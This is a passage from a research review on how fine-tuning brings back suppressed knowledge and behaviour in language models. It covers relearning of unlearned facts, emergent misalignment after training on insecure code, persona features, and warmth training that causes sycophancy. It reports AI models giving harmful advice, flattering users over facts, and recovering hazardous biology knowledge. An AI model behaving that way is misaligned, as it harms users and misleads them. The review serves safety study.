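They confirmed this by adding the fixed wording that begins the answer after a test question and letting the model finish it. The unlearned model then produced the correct name about 90 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues found something similar with safety training, where supplying a few words was often enough to make an aligned model continue a harmful answer. In both cases, training had stopped the model from starting an answer that it could still complete.

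Training on other authors' names makes the fixed wording probable again, which reopens the way to the forgotten answers. In the unlearned model, the gradients from the same-pattern set were also much closer in direction to those from the forgotten questions than the gradients from the same-author set were. Huang and colleagues had proposed that related text revives unlearned knowledge when training on it also shifts the model's predictions towards the forgotten answers. They had topical relations in mind, but their mechanism does not require the relation to be topical, so a shared sentence pattern could produce the same effect.

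Methods that only teach a model to refuse were even easier to reverse. Yoon and colleagues trained some models to answer "I don't know" to questions about the facts to be forgotten. These models stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of same-pattern training.

### Paraphrasing before unlearning

If unlearning targets a repeated pattern instead of the facts, removing the repetition should help. In a remedy they call syntactic diversification, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each forgotten question in a different form and left the answers unchanged. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too much alike. One rewrite described a known author's birth in Kuwait City and then asked, "do you know who it was?" Rewriting the questions reduced their average similarity to the same-pattern set from 0.4513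 to 0.2241.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, same-pattern training no longer recovered any names. Supplying the beginning of the answer still produced 30 percent of the names after 25 steps of unlearning, but none at later checkpoints.

The model forgot in fewer steps and lost less of its other knowledge. On questions about the authors it was meant to remember, the average of three performance measures was 0.3128, compared with 0.1607 after ordinary unlearning. The average for real authors was also higher, at 0.4852 compared with 0.4014, and the average for general facts hardly differed. Rewrites by the much smaller Llama-3-8B protected the names almost as well as those by GPT-4o.

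However, the relearning tests used questions in the original pattern, which the rewritten forget set was designed to avoid. A stronger test would fine-tune the model on other authors' names in the new phrasings, then use internal tests like Kaleem's to check whether the unlearned names had been erased or were only harder to retrieve.

Some kinds of data also cannot be paraphrased. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Oslo, capital of, Norway". A triple has only one form, so the paper argues that protection has to come from changing how the model stores facts.

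### Facts learned in pretraining

The TOFU result may reflect the form in which the model stored the facts. The model learned facts about authors from templated questions during fine-tuning, and the unlearning and testing used the same form. A fact from pretraining may have appeared on hundreds of web pages in as many wordings, and no single pattern would give access to it. TOFU's questions are also synthetic and very unlike a novel, yet they were highly effective at bringing back forgotten material. Their closeness to the unlearned text mattered, but the experiment did not test closeness to pretraining text.

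In one of two smaller experiments on pretrained knowledge, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter trivia. They then fine-tuned it either on prose about the books' main characters or on questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" The prose had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. The questions about other worlds sometimes raised scores above their level before unlearning.

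Scores above the starting point suggest that the model learned something new. Llama-2-7b is a base model, so ten well-formed question-answer pairs could improve its replies on any subject. Fine-tuning the original model on the same ten pairs would show how much of the gain was unrelated to unlearning.

The other experiment used passages from a biochemistry review in the WMDP forget set. The researchers replaced the key terms with nonsense, giving sentences such as "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". Fine-tuning on these sentences restored nearly all the lost answers after about 24 steps, while nonsense questions modelled on the test questions had a much weaker effect. This supports the view that resemblance to the unlearned text matters more than resemblance to the test. But the altered sentences still named ACE, the enzyme they described, and kept much of the wording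 of the original text, so they shared its topic as well as its sentence form.

A larger study suggests the opposite. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama-3-8B unlearn several sets of facts and then retrained it on four fifths of each set to see whether the rest came back. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another. In one test, each fifth covered different school and university subjects, so any recovery had to carry over from some subjects to others. For all three unlearning methods, accuracy on the fifth left out of retraining was at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

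The 88 percent figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scores 60 percent and guessing among four answers gives 25 percent, a ratio of 88 percent means an accuracy of about 53 percent, which restores about 79 percent of the original advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge still came back without any overlap in topic.

Sentence form cannot explain this result the way it explains the TOFU result. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, so the retraining text resembled the test rather than the unlearned text. However, the facts used for retraining had also been unlearned, so relearning them could reverse a general tendency to withhold the whole set. Ordinary fine-tuning data would not necessarily do this.

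Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the ratio was below 35 percent, which is little recovery because guessing alone gives at least 25 percent. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

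This seems to conflict with TOFU, where fine-tuned facts came back easily, but the form of the questions may explain the difference. TOFU's relearning questions had the same form as the unlearned ones, while the birthday questions did not. Perhaps a model must see the original form again to recover a fact it learned in one narrow form, but not to recover a pretrained fact. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and training settings. Testing it would require unlearning pretrained and fine-tuned facts in the same model and varying only the form of the relearning text.

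### Recovery from web text and synthetic instructions

Models can sometimes relearn facts from text chosen for neither its form nor its topic. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used Wikipedia articles to make two models unlearn biology, then fine-tuned them on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. One unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on biology questions from 69.6 to 13.6 percent. Fine-tuning on the web text brought it back to 69.5 percent. Usually 100 training steps were enough. Kodama and colleagues' small networks also recovered erased concepts when trained on unrelated ones.

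Web pages resemble pretraining text, so we would expect this result if such text brings suppressed material back. But Doshi and Stickland did not compare web pages with machine-written text, and a general collection of web pages is likely to include some biology. The unlearned model's accuracy of 13.6 percent is also worse than guessing, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the model giving usable answers again.

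Relearning can repair a damaged model without restoring the targeted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports one such case, in a model that had collapsed under unlearning. But 14 of the 16 substantial recoveries in that study came from models that had not collapsed, so repair probably does not explain most of them.

Klochkov started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned a collection of BBC news articles through fine-tuning and then unlearned some of them. The unlearning method, called mean teacher, keeps the model close to a slowly moving average of its earlier versions to limit damage to its other abilities. Klochkov then fine-tuned the unlearned model on Magpie-Pro-300K-Filtered, a large set of synthetic instructions and replies that is unlikely to overlap with the articles.

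| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about unlearned articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |
| Verbatim continuation of unlearned articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 |

*Results from Klochkov. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.*

The general knowledge score fell during unlearning and recovered after training on the instruction data, so part of the gain could again come from repaired general ability. But the model could still answer questions about the retained articles before this extra training, and its score on them rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 17.9 points on the unlearned articles. A model that had never seen those articles scored 33.1. Most of the gain looks like the return of suppressed facts, and it happened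 without human prose, a related topic or copies of the forgotten sentences.

The wording of the articles hardly returned. Verbatim continuation stayed below 21.8, the score of a model never trained on the unlearned articles. Liu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back almost no long passages from a novel. Synthetic text may restore facts but not exact wording. However, Klochkov did not fine-tune the same model on human-written news, and doing so might also have left the wording suppressed.

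## Tracing misaligned behaviour to pretraining documents, then training on them

Several groups have looked inside models for the origin of a hostile way of talking, because it can't be traced to a single source as a recited page can. One group also searched a million web pages for the kind of text that might have shaped this hostility, then fine-tuned models on the text it found.

### The insecure-code experiment

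Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people short of money and called for the end of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

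Most later studies reuse Betley's eight test questions. In three, the user is bored, needs money quickly or has had enough of their husband. In the other five, the user asks the model to share three thoughts or to say what it would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party, or what it thinks of gender roles. Researchers typically sample at least 30 answers to each question and have another model score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text that happens to look hostile.

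Betley and colleagues made a matching dataset of secure code as a control. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) fine-tuned models from four families on both datasets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

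*Average alignment scores on the eight questions, from Costa and Vicente. Higher is more aligned.*

Training on secure code did not harm the alignment of the two GPT models, so the flaws in the insecure code caused their misalignment, not training on code in general. The Qwen results are less clear because secure code alone cut Qwen3's coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6, so some of its lost alignment probably reflects general damage to the model. By contrast, GPT-4o still scored 95.8 for coherence after training on insecure code.

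Domingues and colleagues point out that misalignment rates depend heavily on the few questions asked, the judge and the cut-off scores. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with the same rate on Betley's questions could misbehave in quite different ways. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. Emergent misalignment therefore holds up under stricter testing, but a gap of a few percentage points between two studies may mean little.

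### Finding a character inside the model

As a model reads each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢ dᵢ.

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is at the current token. The autoencoder learns to reproduce h accurately while keeping almost every aᵢ at zero. Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at a time. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents, because they expected the relevant features to have formed in pretraining.

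They next fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after this training, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. To test the top 1,000, they used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token:

h′ = h + α dᵢ.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If strengthening a feature makes a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it makes a misaligned model stop, the feature helps cause the behaviour. Strong steering can also make answers incoherent, so the researchers capped incoherent answers at 10 percent.

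The researchers interpreted the ten features that stood out by reading the passages that activated each one most. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a wartime transcript in which a German pilot laughs about firing on a crowded market square. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

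Strengthening the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious or careless character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening that character, which also makes its other behaviours more likely. This is a version of the mixture of modes described earlier, and persona features give researchers a partial way to locate the modes.

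The same study gives a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is only a loss of safety training. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 percent for misalignment before fine-tuning, mostly because of a few narrow behaviours. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version.

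### Did the character come from pretraining?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. The researchers had 17 of these copies write about a character with a given trait, such as evil, and about one with the opposite trait. They averaged the activations for each character and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that can steer a model just as a feature can.

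Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Post-training did not create them, since directions from early copies of the model still steered the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction). But the researchers found these directions by prompting, and any model that can write a villain's lines must represent villainy somehow. They did not establish whether bad advice causes misalignment by strengthening these directions.

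*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if an added penalty discourages wider changes. But general misalignment achieves a lower loss, is more robust to perturbations, and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. Pretraining may therefore have made a generally bad character easier to learn than bad behaviour on one subject.

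To test whether pretraining has a causal effect, researchers need to compare models with different pretraining data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did this on a small scale with artificial token sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". They pretrained a small model on both answers, aligned it to give the other answer in every setting, and then fine-tuned it to give the "misaligned" answer in one setting. For a hard task, the behaviour spread further when pretraining had contained more "misaligned" examples. Because neither answer was harmful, the result is evidence about how a suppressed behaviour spreads, but it doesn't show where hostility comes from.

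If emergent misalignment returned a model to its state before alignment, the misaligned model and the base model should do badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues scored both models for harmlessness on each question. The average correlation between their scores was 0.30, both on 320 questions about harmful subjects and on 1,414 everyday questions, which means the scores shared only 9 percent of their variation (0.30 squared).

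Even this overlap need not come from pretraining. It is easier to give harmful advice when answering a question about a risky investment than when summarising a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a model rate, from the prompts alone, how easily each one could lead to a harmful answer. Prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Two unrelated models could therefore tend to fail on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing with a base model from another family, which would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

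The scores of one model fine-tuned on insecure code look even less like a return to the base model's behaviour. On Betley's eight questions, the base model's average harmlessness score was 87.6 and the fine-tuned model's was 90.5. The base model gave more harmful answers about gender roles (77.7 against 98.8) and to a user who was fed up with their husband (67.9 against 93.7). The fine-tuned model did worse with a user who was bored (83.0 against 97.4). The comparison is rough because base models follow instructions poorly, but fine-tuning seems to have produced a different pattern of bad behaviour from the base model's.

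### A darker character or a weaker grip on all characters

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. To test for it, they had models play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, the model rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

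Before fine-tuning, 19 percent of GPT-4o's ratings were at either end of the scale. The figure rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and to 73 percent after insecure code. Repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent. Averaged over the four model families, the researchers' measure of consistency fell by 75 percent after insecure code and by 60 percent after secure code, so most of the loss after insecure code is a general effect of fine-tuning. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam did not detectably decline.

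The researchers looked for the same change inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupy:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, the ratio is 4, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5 percent lower after insecure code than before fine-tuning, a fall about 7 percentage points greater than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of code was only half a point. This is modest evidence from one training run of each kind.

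More tellingly, they found that models that had not been fine-tuned gave care and fairness low ratings when playing toxic characters, whereas the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. A misaligned model therefore does not answer as if it were simply playing a villain.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. The less a test prompt resembled the harmful training data, as measured by the original model's activations, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Models that were simply told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

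These objections count against the simplest version of the persona account, but they don't undermine the steering results. Costa and Vicente think the assistant can shift towards a darker character at the same time as all the model's characters become cruder. If so, the model would have learned only part of the bad behaviour in pretraining, and the rest would come from damage to the model.

### From features to web pages

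In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if the malicious characters came from certain kinds of pretraining document, training on such documents might bring them out again. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As controls, they fine-tuned the same models on good advice about the same subjects.

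To find the features involved, the researchers subtracted each feature's average activity in a model trained on good advice from its average activity in one trained on bad advice. This removes changes that come only from the subject of the advice. From the features whose activity had risen most, they chose 126 whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, mockery or jailbreaks, and steered the ordinary models with each one. About a fifth caused misalignment.

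| Model | Misaligned after bad advice | Misaligned after steering one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |

*Rounded results from Vetter and colleagues. The middle column gives the range over three subjects, and the last gives the best result with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.*

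The rates after bad advice ranged from 16.67 to 35.00 percent, while the rate after good advice never exceeded 0.42 percent. The feature behind the 62 percent in Gemma 3 responds to requests that an assistant take on an evil or "uncensored" character. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried them.

The models' own pretraining data is not public, so the researchers used a public collection of web text instead. For each of 23 features, they ranked a million pages, spread equally over 24 topics, by how strongly each page activated the feature. The top-ranked pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and fan sites.

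The ranking shows what kind of text activates a feature, but not whether such text created it, since a page can strongly activate a feature even if the model never trained on that page. As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-ranked pages for one of its features. This had the expected effect on 21 of the 23 features, making them more active.

### Training on the pages

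The researchers then tested whether training on the pages also produced misaligned behaviour. For one feature in each of three models, they took the top 50,000 pages, removed the poor ones and had Llama-3.1-8B write a question for each remaining page to answer. They made two datasets from the best 1,000 pairs.

For the human-written version, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove menus, adverts and other web clutter, with instructions to preserve the content, tone and voice. For the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer for each page, using the page only as inspiration. As a control, the researchers also built both versions from randomly chosen pages.

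| Training data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top pages | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, random pages | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, top pages | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, random pages | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

*Results from Vetter and colleagues for 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate.*

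The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. With a tenth of the learning rate and half the pages, both Gemma models stayed largely coherent, but under 1 percent of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment and far less incoherence. Pairs made from pages that activated Gemma 3's feature even raised Gemma 2's misalignment rate, to 10.83 percent. That result came from an intermediate learning rate at which the researchers report no runs with human-written text.

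The high incoherence complicates the comparison, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9 percent were misaligned after training on the human-written top pages and 7 percent after training on the synthetic pairs. But random human-written pages gave 11 percent, so villainous content does not explain the result. In Gemma 3, the top pages gave 7 percent and random ones gave 3 percent, so content may have a small effect. These figures rest on a few dozen misaligned answers at most.

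The synthetic versions give a better estimate of how much the content contributed. Across two models and two learning rates, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned after training on pairs from the top pages, compared with 45 of 1,920 after training on pairs from random pages. The odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the top pages. The result is less certain than these counts suggest, because it comes from only eight questions and single training runs, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant by itself.

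Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounted for most of the misalignment. This holds for Gemma 3 at the higher learning rate, where pairs from random pages produced 3.96 percent misalignment and the choice of pages added 6.46 points, for a total of 10.42 percent. In Gemma 2, however, random pages produced 3.75 of the 6.25 points, more than half. The way GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs may explain why random pages had any effect, since it was told not to soften the material or add warnings.

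In the book experiments, fine-tuning on Woolf's prose brought back long passages, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories did not. Here, machine-written text was more effective at bringing back misaligned behaviour than human-written pages, although the human-written pages were much closer to pretraining text. So closeness to pretraining text does not always determine which fine-tuning data brings back suppressed behaviour.

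### What the two versions differed in

Each human-written page had a question attached, and GPT-4o-mini had edited the page to read like an assistant's direct reply. The pages still failed, so the outward format of a conversation is not enough on its own.

The two versions still differed in who was speaking. In an invented example, a fan page says "The duke locked the village well until everyone obeyed him." If a suitable question is added before this text, the assistant is describing a villain. A new answer based on the same page might say "Lock the well, and they will obey you," which makes the assistant speak as the villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs may attach a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant. A page about a character would not necessarily do so, even if it strongly activated the feature.

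The kind of request matters too. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful responses to one kind of request about one subject, such as requests for medical advice, and tested them on other combinations of request and subject. Misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of request on a new subject than to a new kind of request on the same subject. It also spread easily between advice and tutoring, which both tell the user what to do. Betley's questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so training on stories about villains may do little to bring out misaligned answers to them, just as questions about a forgotten author's life did little to recover the author's name.

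The synthetic answers may also have been more harmful. A model writing from scratch can turn a vague theme into clear bad advice, while an edited page keeps whatever the original author wrote. To choose which pairs to keep, the researchers used scoring instructions that gave the lowest mark to answers that were "controversial", among other faults. This may have removed some of the most villainous pages from both versions.

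### The chemistry answers

The human-written chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues collected appear to be a counterexample. One dataset contained the most upvoted answers to a set of questions, and the other contained the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

Both datasets contain human-written answers on the same subject and in the same format, so the difference in their effects must come from the answers themselves. Downvoted answers are probably more often wrong, careless or rude. It is harder to see why the upvoted answers caused any misalignment.

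Tests by Wang and colleagues on other human-written data suggest a reason. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real code with and without security flaws, on good and bad solutions to maths problems, and on general questions and answers. The models quickly became incoherent and misaligned. Among versions that were still largely coherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset. The faulty datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than the sound ones, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

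Zhang and colleagues also found some misalignment from good human answers and more from bad ones. They give no rates for the two datasets, and their main measures are average harmlessness and alignment scores with no cut-off for coherence. They told the judge not to count gibberish as harmful, but a slightly confused model can still give crude or reckless advice. The chemistry result may therefore be the effect that Wang and colleagues saw and considered probably different from emergent misalignment.

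### Format or phrasing?

The best evidence that format matters comes from Li and colleagues, who kept the content of harmful datasets but changed its form. They turned bad medical advice and statements of odd tastes in music and art into code-completion tasks. For example, a wrong answer about blood donation became a short program. They also turned insecure code into coding advice. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

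They report that the rates dropped both when advice was rewritten as code and when code was rewritten as advice. This makes it hard to say that the advice format is always more dangerous. Rewriting may also have made the harm less obvious, whatever the new format. But the change is large enough that a comparison of human and machine text has to hold format constant.

Format could explain part of the gap between the chemistry answers and the web pages. The chemistry answers were real replies to real questions, while the web pages were written for other purposes and had questions added later. But the human-written maths solutions and general answers that Wang and colleagues used were also real replies, and they caused almost no misalignment in models that stayed coherent. Human authorship and an answer format are therefore not enough together to cause much misalignment, though these answers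 were rarely malicious, so they don't rule out an effect from harmful human advice.

Machine phrasing may matter mainly because it damages the model less. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes, often too slight to notice at a glance, to the answers in four human-written datasets. Training on the new versions caused less incoherence and less misalignment. If machine phrasing itself made a model hostile, misalignment should have increased. A model already predicts machine-written answers fairly well, so it can probably learn their content without changing much else. Human-written text may make the model incoherent before it has learned to behave like the character in the text.

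A result from reinforcement learning fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. The model learned from its own answers rather than from supplied harmful text, and its own answers are as close to its current outputs as training text can be.

The downvoted chemistry answers would make a good test. Researchers could fine-tune one model on the original answers, a second on lightly machine-edited versions, and a third on the same material rewritten by people as encyclopedia articles, then compare the models at the same level of coherence. If format is what matters, only the first two should become misaligned. If machine phrasing is necessary, only the second should. The first model's result would also show whether human-written answers can cause emergent misalignment at all, or whether the scores Zhang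 and colleagues reported came from general damage.

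## Rewriting experiments: the same content in a different style

A rewriting experiment, like the test proposed for the chemistry answers, changes only the style of the training examples. Both training sets have the same questions, the same facts and the same number of examples, so if models trained on them behave differently, the cause must be something that the rewriting changed. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, replaced novels with machine-written stories, which changed the plots, the vocabulary and the authorship at once.

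Rewriting an answer in a different style can still change its content. Suppose someone asks whether a new mole needs attention, and the original answer is "See a doctor this week." A friendlier version might be "I know how worrying this is, and it's most likely nothing, but do get it checked." The rewriter has added the medical opinion that the mole is probably harmless. A model trained on thousands of such answers could learn to play down risks as well as to sound friendly. Rewriting can also change the length of the answers or make them harder for the model to predict.

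Even in a well-controlled experiment, a measured change in behaviour can have several causes. The new style may bring back behaviours that accompany it in human-written text, or the training may weaken a safeguard. The behaviour may also have hardly changed, and the judge, usually another language model, may have misclassified an unfamiliar tone as bad conduct.

### Warm answers and wrong facts

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot replies to sound like a close friend, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across six kinds of exchange, including refusals, so that the training would not teach a model to stop refusing.

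They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on questions with known answers. Before fine-tuning, the models got 4 to 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

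The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 when it expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user.

Lost safeguards probably don't explain the extra errors, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. General damage is also unlikely in most of the models, since their scores on general knowledge and mathematics exams held up. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors to 6.99 points. Tone probably biased GPT-4o's grading less than it could in a test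 of alignment, because GPT-4o was checking answers against known facts and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human ones.

### The cold control

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be cold, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. They trained three of the models on this version. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of them.

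An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the full rewriting instructions. It describes the cold set as the warm set with the warmth removed. If so, any factual errors GPT-4o introduced while making replies warm would probably have remained in the cold versions, and such errors could not explain the gap.

However, the warm instructions also asked for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, and the cold instructions asked GPT-4o to remove them. These are partly content rather than style, as in the example of the mole. The comparison is also less even for GPT-4o than for the two open models. The researchers found training on cold replies unstable and used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 for them, compared with 0.25 for the warm replies. The cold training may therefore have changed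 GPT-4o less.

### Training on the original replies

Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on ChatGPT's original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three small models on the original replies, warm rewrites, or an "adaptive" version with a tone suited to the subject, such as a direct one for mathematics.

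| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

*Average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions, calculated from the results of Shi and colleagues.*

Across the three models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training text and the later task. The ShareGPT conversations have many turns, while the tests mostly ask single questions.

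This is a serious objection, but it does not explain why the cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of conversation. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold sets, whereas the untouched replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and training on them may teach a newer model to answer like an older one. A fairer control would have GPT-4o rewrite every reply in its ordinary tone, and would include both large and small models.

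In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples related to the tests. GPT-4o wrote the answers in either a uniformly warm tone or a tone suited to the subject. Training on the warm answers lowered scores on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions by at most 3 points. But many of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets as the tests, so practice on similar questions may have hidden a loss caused by warmth.

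The uniformly warm models did worse than the adaptive ones on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. They scored 27, 22 and 55 percent, compared with 42, 51 and 62 percent for the adaptive models. Like the results for sad and mistaken users, this suggests that warmth does the most harm when an honest answer is unwelcome. However, in the ShareGPT experiment, the models trained on the original replies scored even lower on MASK than the warm ones, which complicates this interpretation.

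### Where the link between warmth and error comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human-written text, friendly language often accompanies an unwillingness to contradict. Strengthening a model's friendly language would then bring back that unwillingness, which would be a case of reactivation. They also suggest that the link may come from alignment, if the people who rated model answers preferred warm answers to correct ones. A simpler possibility is that the rewritten replies directly taught the model to validate users.

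Prompting the original models to be warm also made some of them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The link between warmth and lower accuracy therefore did not depend entirely on the new training data. However, the prompt also asked for validation, which may have contributed to the drop. The effects of warm prompts vary widely. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2 to 62.0 percent but raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent.

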